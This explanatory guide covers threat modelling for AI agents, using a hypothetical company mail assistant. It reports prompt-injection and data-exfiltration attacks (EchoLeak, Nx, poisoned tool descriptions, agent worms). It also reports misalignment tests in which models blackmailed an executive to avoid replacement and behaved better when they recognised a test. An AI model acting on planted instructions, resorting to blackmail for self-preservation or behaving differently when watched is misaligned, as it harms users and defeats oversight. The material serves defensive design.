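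Criminals have already exploited agents as confused deputies. In August 2025 attackers put malicious code into packages of Nx, a tool for programmers. According to Matsuoka, the code looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q agents on each infected computer and tried to run them with options that skip requests for permission, to help find sensitive files. The agents had access to the files and the malicious code could start them, so the attackers could try this without tampering with the models.

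### Tools that change after approval

A threat model describes a tool as it was on the day of the review, but a later update can make the tool unsafe. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to insert an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into Amazon Q's official extension for a popular code editor. The instruction went out to users in version 1.84.0, and having approved an earlier version did not protect them. Amazon determined that the attacker's syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, and it released a clean version.

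Tools can also change without an update to the agent. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which an outside server sends the model a description of each tool it offers. Since the model reads the description, whoever controls the server can put instructions in it.

Schneider gives the example of a tool that checks a project for outdated software. Its description also contains instructions for the model to read files containing passwords and pass their contents to the tool, supposedly for a security audit, and a note that it need not tell the user. The server could offer a clean description at approval and switch to this one a week later. The agent's developers can prevent this switch by storing the approved description and rejecting any other. Matsuoka rates attacks through tool descriptions as laboratory results, with no evidence so far that criminals use them widely.

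The mail assistant has few tools, but its team doesn't control the rented model or the document search. If either changes, a false entry such as entry 3 could become true, so the draft should record which versions and permissions the team reviewed.

### Ways out that nobody counted

If the user's screen loads images from the web, data can leave the company through the mail assistant's answer as well as through outgoing mail. The assistant's team considers only outgoing mail. A rule that the user must approve every outgoing email would do nothing about entry 14, because the assistant sends no email in that case.

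This was a known problem before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher reported in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, as characters that the user couldn't see. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs had an attack that needed no click. Willison counted about a dozen products with similar flaws by June 2025.

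Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in another product, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. This stops any data from leaving through links, but users lose working links to their sources. Allowing only approved sites is less disruptive, but each site has to be checked. In EchoLeak, the approved Teams address would forward a request to any server, so the approved list didn't limit where the data could go.

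### Approvals that people stop reading

Many teams respond to the threats above by having a person approve risky actions. This approval step creates a new threat, entry 15, which is easy to forget because it applies only if the mail assistant's team adds such a step.

Suppose a user approves 30 messages on each of 230 working days, or 6,900 a year. If one of them is harmful, a user who always clicks "approve" will be right more than 99.9% of the time and will get almost no feedback that would encourage more care.

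The idea that repeated requests wear approvers down is only an argument. Schneider includes tired approvers in an attack scenario but cites no incident or measurement. *Are You Sure?*, the closest experiment, found that few participants noticed deception through an agent, but it did not test whether repeated requests had worn them down. The idea is still plausible enough to affect the design. The assistant could ask for approval only for unusual messages, such as those that send a confidential document to a new address.

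An approval step also depends on what the user sees. If the model writes the summary that the user approves, an attacker may be able to influence it, so the program should show the real recipient and the full message instead. Both the EchoLeak email and Schneider's hostile tool description contained instructions for the model to keep quiet about what it was doing.

### Trust between agents

Schneider describes a hypothetical customer-service system with four agents: one talks to customers, one looks up information, one can change accounts and move money, and one supervises. A customer hides instructions in a support ticket. The agent that talks to customers passes them on, and the agent that can move money follows them because they come from inside the system. The supervisor logs a normal exchange.

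The mail assistant's diagram contains only one assistant, so its team might dismiss the threat of an attack spreading between assistants. But if everyone in the company gets an assistant, the assistants will exchange text through ordinary mail. A forwarded attack would arrive from a colleague's real address, so a rule that allows internal mail would let it in. In a laboratory experiment called Morris-II, researchers made hostile text spread between email assistants. In another, AgentWorm, a single message caused a lasting infection that spread through several agents, although isolating the agents from the systems they ran on stopped it. Matsuoka found no such outbreak on the open internet.

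Agents that work together can also do worse than a single agent, even with no attacker present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team made up of a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

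No software could do both. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

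The agents' transcripts suggest that the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. They kept to their own parts of the job, much as reviewers do when they approve a system one component at a time. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but in the news task they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels. All five tested models were also Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

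Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. If the mail assistant's team later splits reading, searching and sending among separate agents, it should record in its threat model which agent checks the combined result.

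### Harm with no attacker

An agent can follow its instructions and still do damage if the instructions are wrong. Matsuoka describes security tests in which evaluators asked models to attack simulated targets. Anthropic reported that the instructions in its tests wrongly said the internet was unavailable, and the models at first mistook real targets for simulated ones. In one incident from such tests, a model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems. The models were pursuing their assigned task, so this is a different threat from a model that means to cause harm.

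The mail assistant could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. It may have a note that someone handles a client's contracts, and the note will remain after that person moves to a competitor. Entry 17 is based on reasoning, not on a documented case of a stale note. The fix takes little work, though. The program can date each note and have the assistant check old ones before it sends anything confidential.

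### What two public lists catch and miss

Teams can check a first draft for omissions against a published list. OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, introduced the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, presents a framework called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the marketplace of agents at the top, and lists 50 threats to the layers and five that cross between them.

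This table compares the two lists' headings with the nine omissions and gives the strongest evidence for each omission.

| Omission | OWASP heading | MAESTRO entry | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in tool results | Agent goal hijack | Compromised retrieval pipelines, in part | Attacks on real products |
| Memory that carries a compromise forward | Memory and context poisoning | None | Laboratory for notes; an incident for settings files |
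| Harmless steps that combine | None of its own | Cross-layer threats, in part | Attack on a real product (EchoLeak) |
| Authority put to work for someone else | Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege escalation, in part | Incident (Nx) |
| Tools that change | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain attacks | Incident without damage (Amazon Q) |
| Links and images as ways out | None of its own | None | Attacks on real products |
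| Approvals that people stop reading | Human-agent trust exploitation | None | Argument |
| Trust between agents | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agent impersonation and attacks on messages | Laboratory |
| Harm with no attacker | Rogue agents, in part | Goal misalignment, in part | Incidents for false instructions; argument for stale notes |

The OWASP list fits the mail assistant better. Its main gap is that no heading covers how data gets out. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as their example of goal hijack, which is how the attack begins. A team working from that heading alone could spend all its effort on detecting hostile emails and never consider images as a way for data to get out.

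MAESTRO names prompt injection only once, as something a malicious user types into a chatbot, but the mail assistant's main danger is text from people who aren't its users. Many other MAESTRO entries don't apply to this design, including seven about AI agents used as security tools and several about agent marketplaces, registries and pricing. A team that copied the whole list would make its draft much longer and less precise.

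However, MAESTRO has an entry on private data leaking through logs and monitoring screens, which the OWASP headings and the nine omissions don't cover. Entry 4 in the mail assistant's draft calls for better logs. These would contain text from confidential mail and documents, so someone has to decide who may read the logs.

A place on the OWASP list doesn't prove that a threat is common. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks are "not theoretical", but their announcement names an example for only six of the ten. One is EchoLeak, which has no known victims. Another is Amazon Q, which they describe as agents using legitimate tools destructively, although Amazon found that the malicious code never ran. The four without an example are privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust, though the Nx attack now provides one for at least privilege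 abuse.

The headings are also too broad to serve as entries in a threat model. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for agents that conceal things and act on their own, while Schneider's slides use it for agents that nobody authorised but everyone relies on. A draft that says only "rogue agents" could mean either. Schneider suggests tracing attack paths through the design first, then using the OWASP list to name the threats found and look up known defences, and finally checking MAESTRO's layers for parts of the system that nobody has considered.

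## Which threats are too far-fetched to include?

The mail assistant's draft now has 17 entries, and the team could add dozens more from public lists. To keep the draft usable, the team also needs grounds for taking entries out. An entry should pass four tests:

- It describes a path from a named source to a named harm in this system. Entry 3, on rewriting company documents, fails because the document search can't write.
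- It concerns something the system has. Entry 8, the theft of the model's weights, would suit a company that runs its own model, but this company rents one.
- It differs from the other entries in its path or its remedy. White text in an email and hidden comments in an attachment are two forms of entry 2 and don't need entries of their own.
- The answer to it could change a decision. A hostile state might bribe an engineer at the model's provider. But if the team would rent the same model with the same permissions whatever the odds, the entry achieves nothing.

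*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also excludes threats that depend on features the system doesn't have, such as threats to tool calling for any agent that can't call tools.

The path test applies to attackers as well as attacks. The *MATRA* case study covers a developer who runs a booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, for jobs such as answering customers' email. It includes only the sources of harm with a credible motive and a workable way in: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. It leaves out state-sponsored attackers, which were in its starting catalogue.

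Some threats are too far-fetched because the attacker would already need more power than the attack could give them. Someone who controls the company's mail server has no reason to trick the assistant into forwarding mail. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Mickens on Security*, quotes James Mickens's satire of threat models whose villains have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers".

Having no obvious reason to be attacked is a poor reason to leave out a threat, because many attackers send the same phishing email to everybody. Low probability isn't a good enough reason either if someone can choose the input. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2400. If 10^100 of them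 make the program misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10^2300 chance of doing so. Trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program can search for one deliberately.

The mail assistant's team can therefore learn almost nothing about entry 2 from the chance that an ordinary email happens to contain a working instruction. For an accident such as entry 5, in which the assistant quotes a confidential document to a customer, the ordinary error rate is the right measure.

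### Four entries about OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages, and users can extend it with "skills" that outsiders publish in a marketplace called ClawHub. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model from February, has 22 entries. It arranges them according to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American research organisation. The project has good reason to keep a threat model, because in the same month MITRE (2026) published an investigation of critical OpenClaw incidents that security researchers had reported.

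OpenClaw's *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)* includes an entry in which an attacker sends test messages to find out which chat accounts an AI manages. The maintainers list no specific defence and suggest considering random delays before replies. They rate the remaining risk as low because of the "limited value from discovery alone". Finding the accounts does no harm by itself, and an attacker could skip this step by sending hostile instructions to every account and waiting to see which one obeys. Random delays would also make the agent slower for its owner. Still, ATLAS follows attacks from their first step to their last, and a burst of test messages could warn the owner of an attack. The entry would be more useful as an opening step in the entry on prompt injection than as a separate threat.

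The entry on attackers running commands on the user's computer describes prompt injection followed by a bypass of the approval step, each of which has its own entry in the threat model. But the maintainers recommend a different remedy here than for the bypass, where they suggest converting commands to a standard form before checking them and blocking more of them. For this entry, they recommend running commands by default in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage even when an attacker gets past the approvals. A team that merged the entries would need to keep this recommendation.

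Another entry, in which an attacker changes the agent's settings to keep access to it, should stay, but with an outsider added as a source. The maintainers rate the remaining risk as medium because the attack "requires local access". The agent itself has that access, so an outsider's email could make it loosen its own restrictions, and the change would outlast the session. The *MATRA* case study lists a settings change that weakens security among its nine harmful outcomes and rates the impact as high. The entry would seem pointless if it covered only people with local access, because they can already do a great deal of harm and OpenClaw's security guide treats anyone who can change the settings as a trusted operator.

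The last example comes from *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), which applies the MAESTRO framework to the same software and lists more than 35 threats. In one of them, an attacker guesses the eight-character code that OpenClaw uses to approve a new contact. Each character has 29 possible values, so there are 29^8, or about 500 billion, possible codes. A code expires after an hour, and each channel can have at most three requests pending.

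At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker could make 3.6 million guesses in that hour. Even if the chat service let them all through, the chance of hitting one of three valid codes would be about 1 in 46,000. The team can strike out this entry but should write down why, because a developer might later shorten the code to four characters. There would then be only about 707,000 possible codes, and the same attacker could try them all in 12 minutes.

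Huang's list also has entries that aren't threats. "Missing Safety Evaluations" and "No Runtime Behavior Anomaly Detection" are defences that OpenClaw lacks, with no particular source or path. They belong among the remedies for other entries. Two other entries, on exposed keys for model providers and on credentials in plain text, have nearly the same path, in which someone reads a file on the computer. They also share a remedy, the operating system's protected store for passwords, so they could be one entry with both examples.

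### What surplus entries cost

Unnecessary threats take time to write up and discuss, and more time if the team tests them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* describes tests of a research assistant against 22 threats. The testers paired each threat with 21 attacks and ran each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. One irrelevant threat would have added 105 runs.

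They also take attention away from more serious threats, as the study by Tuma and colleagues suggests. It covered 15 people from two vehicle companies. At each company, two teams analysed the same system. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end. The other first decided which data mattered most and skipped the kinds of threat that could not affect that data. For instance, if only the integrity of a truck's software has high priority, a team can skip information disclosure and denial of service.

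Teams using either approach found the same number of threats in the time available, but the ordinary STRIDE teams found half as many high-priority threats and more medium- and low-priority ones. There were only four teams, so differences between the people could explain some of this. The faster approach also assumes that the serious threats are where the team expects them. The researchers saw nothing to contradict this assumption, but they did not test it.

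Important entries can get lost even in a fairly short list. OpenClaw's maintainers gave a priority to 13 of their 22 entries. The other nine include the test messages to chat accounts, which hardly need a priority, but also an entry in which injected instructions make the agent send sensitive data in a message. For a mail assistant, that would be among the worst threats on the list. The maintainers suggest asking the user to confirm new recipients, but they left this remedy out of their summary of recommendations. The length of the list may not have caused these oversights, but a longer list would make them more likely.

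Dramatic entries often crowd out others. Drawing on many sources, Schneier writes in *Psychology of Security* that people tend to exaggerate risks that are spectacular, rare, new or much discussed, and play down those that are common and familiar. A team may therefore spend an hour on foreign spies and forget entry 17, in which the assistant trusts an old note about who works for a client.

Finally, a defence can stop an agent from doing its job. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured this effect in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) for a defence called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The surrounding software tracks where each piece of data came from and stops it from going anywhere the rules forbid. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such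 as handling email and bank payments, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

With CaMeL, the agent therefore failed about one in every 12 tasks that it would otherwise have completed. That loss may be worth accepting for protection from hidden instructions, which attackers do use. A team that accepted the same loss to stop an impossible attack would gain no protection.

OpenClaw's maintainers chose not to require approval by default when the agent runs commands on a trusted user's computer. The security guide describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Whether that is wise depends on whose messages the agent reads, but the guide states the choice openly, so an owner who disagrees can change the setting.

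### The case for listing freely

A team that rejects odd ideas too early can miss real threats. MIRI retells a story from the blog *Freedom to Tinker* about companies that sent automated mail from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They presumably assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with bounced messages that included bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq. A reviewer who insisted on a specific harm at the first meeting would probably have rejected this threat.

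Unfamiliar entries can also teach a team something. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied their three methods to the small company's email system, and seven of the company's developers read a report of the results. They consistently picked prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One wrote of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." The developers gave lower marks for usefulness to the method that focused on attacks on the model, which were less relevant to the company because it only rents the model.

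A lack of research also does not show that a threat is far-fetched. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly the attack takes effect. Only 6.3% of the placements were for slow-acting attacks on groups of agents, the market for tools and oversight, although Chu rates these threats as the most severe. One person did all the sorting, and a lack of papers on an attack may also mean that it is hard to carry out. Still, a team that included only well-studied threats would leave out any that researchers had not yet studied.

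These are reasons to let people list threats freely and prune the list afterwards. OpenClaw works this way. Contributors who are unsure how serious a threat is can just describe its impact, and the maintainers check that it is feasible before they add it. The mail assistant's team could do the same and move whatever fails the tests to a separate list, with the reason and the change that would bring it back:

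| Discarded threat | Reason | Bring it back if |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant rewrite company documents (entry 3). | The document search can't write. | The search service gets permission to write. |
| An outsider copies the model's weights from the company's servers (entry 8). | Only the provider has the weights. | The company starts running its own model. |
| An outsider works out that an AI answers the mail. | This does no harm by itself. | The company needs to keep the assistant's use secret. |

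Teams often prune their threat lists badly or not at all. OpenClaw's February threat model put nothing explicitly out of scope. The current version, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, refers readers to a list of exclusions in another file and describes several improved defences. But it has the same 22 threats, and the same nine still lack a priority.

The exclusions need care too. OpenClaw's security guide lists kinds of report that the maintainers usually close without action. Some obviously fail the path test, such as complaints about missing signature checks on a Discord connection that doesn't exist in the code. The maintainers also close reports of prompt injection that doesn't get past a permission check, sandbox or other boundary. This makes sense for bug reports, because no patch to OpenClaw will make a language model immune to hidden instructions.

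An owner would make a serious mistake by using the same exclusion in a threat model. In the *MATRA* case study, a customer's email makes the agent look up other customers' records and send them out with tools it is allowed to use. No boundary fails, yet *MATRA* gave this scenario its highest risk score. OpenClaw's own threat model also puts direct prompt injection in its top priority group. The maintainers state that the exclusions apply to vulnerability reports, so the danger is in copying them into a threat model, which has a different purpose.

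Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants usually left the effect of their assumptions unstated, which shows how easily reasons go unrecorded. Still, a bad decision to discard a threat is easier to correct if the team has written down the threat and the reason, and there will be no such record if the team never lets anyone propose the threat.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

A team can also shorten its list by changing the design so that fewer things have to go right. The idea comes from writing on the "security mindset", a habit of thought. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* quotes an example from Schneier's essay on it: SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables so that the police can identify the property. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police.

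Yudkowsky's dialogue distinguishes two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and adding a defence against each. The harder skill is looking for the assumptions that the system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer, for example, puts a file of passwords somewhere hard to reach. When someone points out that an attacker might still read it, the programmer encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so an attacker might make it do the same. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file still has no password to type in, so the system no longer depends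 on keeping the file secret.

Adding more hidden keys helps less than it seems to. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding each key, and those chances were independent, the attacker would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of finding all of seven keys. But one flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk would reveal all seven, so the true chance is at least the chance of such a flaw. Code written to hide the extra keys may even introduce such a flaw.

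Entries 2, 7 and 9 are all worse because the mail assistant's document search can open more files than the user can. The team would do better to run the search with the user's own rights than to respond to entry 2 with separate filters for white text, hidden comments and instructions in other languages. That change would remove entry 7, and hidden instructions in an email or a document could expose only files that the user may read. Entry 12 would remain, because a colleague could still ask for a file that the user may open and the colleague may not.

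This approach has limits. The dialogue itself warns that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and it recommends backing up the main defence with others. The two skills may also differ only in degree, since people usually discover a bad assumption by imagining an attack on it. An agent's developers also can't remove every assumption. They rely on the model to follow their instructions most of the time, but they can limit what happens when it doesn't.

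### Does the model itself belong on the list?

In the entries so far, attackers misuse the model or it makes mistakes. A harder case is a model that works against the people who run it even though nobody has hijacked it. This threat is spectacular, new and much discussed, so people are likely to exaggerate it, going by Schneier's list. The evidence therefore deserves a close look, and most of it comes from tests.

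Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes experiments with 16 models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company, had a harmless business goal and could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the mail that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model could then use the affair to blackmail the executive. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the same idea had already appeared in the system card for Claude 4. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model and its tests.)

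The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. When both were true, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. In other scenarios, models leaked secret defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to a person's death. Directly instructing models not to do such things made this behaviour less common but did not stop it.

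An obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers deliberately closed off every harmless way for the model to reach its goal, and they report that models preferred ethical options when any were available. A rate of 96% in such a scenario therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for an assistant that sorts invoices. Anthropic also knew of no real case at the time, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the threat had a path but wasn't known to have occurred.

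But the artificial setting may have made the models behave better as well as worse. In one version, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did, according to its September 2025 system card. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

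The remaining objection is that a team that rents a model can't inspect its training, and watching every action for signs of a hidden aim would be expensive. But a team that already limits what a hijacked agent can do may not need to do much more. The program that runs the tools receives the same request whether a stranger's email or the model's own aim produced it. If the program sends mail only to approved addresses, it will refuse all others in either case. David C's exercise of assuming that an attacker has direct access to the tools works just as well if the model is the attacker.

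In the *MATRA* case study, a developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The model omits the payment condition from its database command, so it also cancels old bookings that customers have paid for. Read-only access to the database would prevent this accident, and it would also block such a command from a hijacked model or one with an aim of its own. *MATRA* estimates that this restriction lowers the risk of corrupted bookings from 6 to 3 on a scale that runs to 9, though these scores are expert judgements. The developer would also have to cancel bookings some other way.

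The argument that such limits are enough fails in at least four situations. The first is when the limits depend on who wrote the text the assistant reads. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the assistant loses privileges when it reads a stranger's email. A model with its own aim could act on it without reading such an email, and it would keep its full privileges in a session that contains only the user's request.

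An assistant can also do harm through the channels it is permitted to use. A list of approved recipients helps against an outside attacker who wants confidential documents, because the attacker has to get them out of the company. It doesn't prevent blackmail, which takes only a message to an employee, because sending such messages is part of the assistant's job.

Testing is also less reliable for a model's own misconduct. A team can replay a hostile email to see whether the assistant obeys it, but it can't be sure of recreating the conditions that would trigger misconduct by the model itself. If the model recognises the test, a good result may not carry over to real use.

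Some teams have a second copy of the model check outgoing mail. If a hostile email hijacks the assistant, a copy that never saw the email may well catch what the assistant is doing. But if the problem is in the model itself, both copies may have it.

For the mail assistant, the model should therefore have its own entry, number 18: "With no attacker involved, the model uses what it reads in the mail to put pressure on an employee, or hides what it has done." The entry passes the fourth test because it changes the design, though only slightly. The limits on searching and sending apply in every session, the program keeps its logs where the model can't edit them, and a copy of the same model is never the only check on outgoing mail. If the assistant could only summarise messages for its user, with no tools and no notes, most of these measures would not apply, and the team could replace entry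 18 with a line about misleading summaries.

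## How much effort does a given design deserve?

The mail assistant's threat model now has 16 live entries, and its team could spend an afternoon on them or a month. Some security departments save effort by threat-modelling only their riskiest systems. Shostack (2021), in *Fast, Cheap and Good*, asks how they know which systems those are, since judging a system's risk is already a kind of threat modelling. Sorting systems by risk therefore has to be quick enough to do for every design. A good way to start sorting agents is by what they can read, reach and do.

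### Sorting by what the agent can do

Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. If any of the three parts were missing, the theft would fail because the assistant would have no instruction from the attacker, no private data to steal or no way to send it out.

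A filter that detects most attacks doesn't remove any of the three. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
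- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Property C is broader than the outgoing channel in Willison's trifecta. For example, an agent that deletes company files on a stranger's orders but sends nothing out breaks Meta's rule without having the full trifecta.

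The mail assistant reads text from strangers (A), can open most of the company's documents (B), and both sends mail and writes notes (C). Meta works through a similar example, "Email-Bot", and suggests a way to remove each property. This table applies those suggestions to the mail assistant.

| Property dropped | Change to the design | What users lose | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
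| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders. | Help with new customers | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. |
| B | It has no access to documents or the existing inbox. | Most of its purpose | It sends harmful mail in the user's name. |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients or after approval. | Speed | The user approves without reading. |

Rebholz (2025), in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, criticises all three options for Email-Bot. Attackers often take over real accounts and write to the owner's contacts, an assistant without access to the inbox can do little, and requiring approval moves the burden to the user. Rebholz's company sells security for AI workflows, but the objections are sound. The third option also doesn't cover the notes. Writing a note changes state, so fully dropping C requires removing the notes or checking them too.

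Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, as Willison reports. Anthropic published the figure in support of a feature that replaces most approvals, and people may read mail that goes out under their own name more carefully than they read commands. Even so, a design that depends on the user catching entry 2 is weaker than it looks.

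A list of trusted recipients can also fail, even when the recipient is the agent's own user, who seems the safest choice. A May 2026 post in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its user without approval, and those emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the request for the image could send an attacker download links for the user's files.

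Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, criticised Meta's Rule of Two diagram for marking the pairing of A and C as "safe", because an agent with that pair can do harm even if it has no private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things. That makes the rule consistent, but the team must then decide which systems matter, which is a large part of threat modelling.

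The rule also doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker. Meta lists agents' mistakes, made-up information and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. For the mail assistant, the rule therefore misses entries 5, 17 and 18. An agent with all three properties clearly needs a closer look, but one with only two may need one too.

This sorting would matter less if models stopped obeying planted instructions, and the best ones are quickly getting better at resisting them. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios. None of its 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that might still succeed, in which a software package's instructions look like ordinary setup steps but install a program that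 steals data. The tests also covered programming, not office mail, so the mail assistant's team shouldn't use them to justify a shorter review.

### Damage that lasts or spreads

The trifecta shows whether an attacker could steal data but not how bad the theft would be. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about an agent. What untrusted content does it take in? What can it do, and on whose behalf? How far would the damage reach, and how severe would it be? Could the company see what the agent had done?

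Even if the answer to the first question is "nothing", an agent can misread an honest request or act on stale data. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, considers the risk specific to agents near zero in that case, which is too strong a conclusion. Clinton's own example also shows how a team can underestimate an agent that reads only trusted text.

The example is an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It could read the company's logs, post in Slack and draft a report. The reviewers found no untrusted content, and the worst outcome they could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 Anthropic gave the agent a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any person arrived and asked another agent over Slack to write the fix. A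 person reviewed the code before it went live, so no harm followed.

Clinton concludes that a team should limit an agent's access and actions regardless of what today's model seems able to do. The incident also suggests that permission to post messages can give an agent the powers of whoever reads them. If the mail assistant can write to an address where software processes orders automatically, it can place orders, even though its design includes no "order" tool.

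Irreversible actions deserve extra time. Clinton recommends that a person review any destructive or one-way decision by an agent that takes in untrusted text. The company can't recall an email with everyone's salaries in it. A false note is partly reversible, since the company can delete it if somebody finds it, but deleting it doesn't undo the mail that the assistant has already sent because of it.

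The number of people affected can change the ranking again. A reply in the wrong tone embarrasses one user, but if an attacker gets the search account to open restricted files, everyone with a record in those files may suffer, including people who have never used the assistant. Entry 7 therefore deserves more time than its plain wording suggests, and so does any entry about notes if all users share one set of notes.

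### What the protection is worth

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model in 2002 for deciding how much to spend on security. It uses these quantities:

- v is the probability of a loss if the company spends nothing more.
- L is the size of the loss in dollars.
- z is the amount that the company spends on security.
- α and β describe how well the spending works.

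The breach function gives the probability of a loss after the spending. One of the two forms that Gordon and Loeb studied is:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

total cost = L × v / (αz + 1)^β + z

Early spending helps most. Suppose the mail assistant has v = 0.2, L = $2,000,000, α = 0.0001 and β = 1. With no spending, the expected loss is $400,000. The first $10,000 doubles the denominator from 1 to 2, which halves the expected loss and saves $200,000. The sixth $10,000 raises the denominator from 6 to 7 and saves only about $9,500, less than the $10,000 spent.

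The best amount is the point where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar. For β = 1 that is:

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Here αvL is 40 and its square root is about 6.32, so the best amount to spend is about $53,200. Spending that much lowers the probability of a loss from 20% to about 3.2%. Spending and expected loss then total roughly $116,500.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for both of their breach functions, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the mail assistant, that ceiling is about $147,200, well above the best amount. The ceiling doesn't hold for every breach function, though. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one that could justify spending up to 50%, and found others that came close to 100% after slightly loosening the model's conditions. In the 50% example, each extra dollar still helps less than the one before, but the benefit falls slowly,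 so a larger amount of spending is worthwhile.

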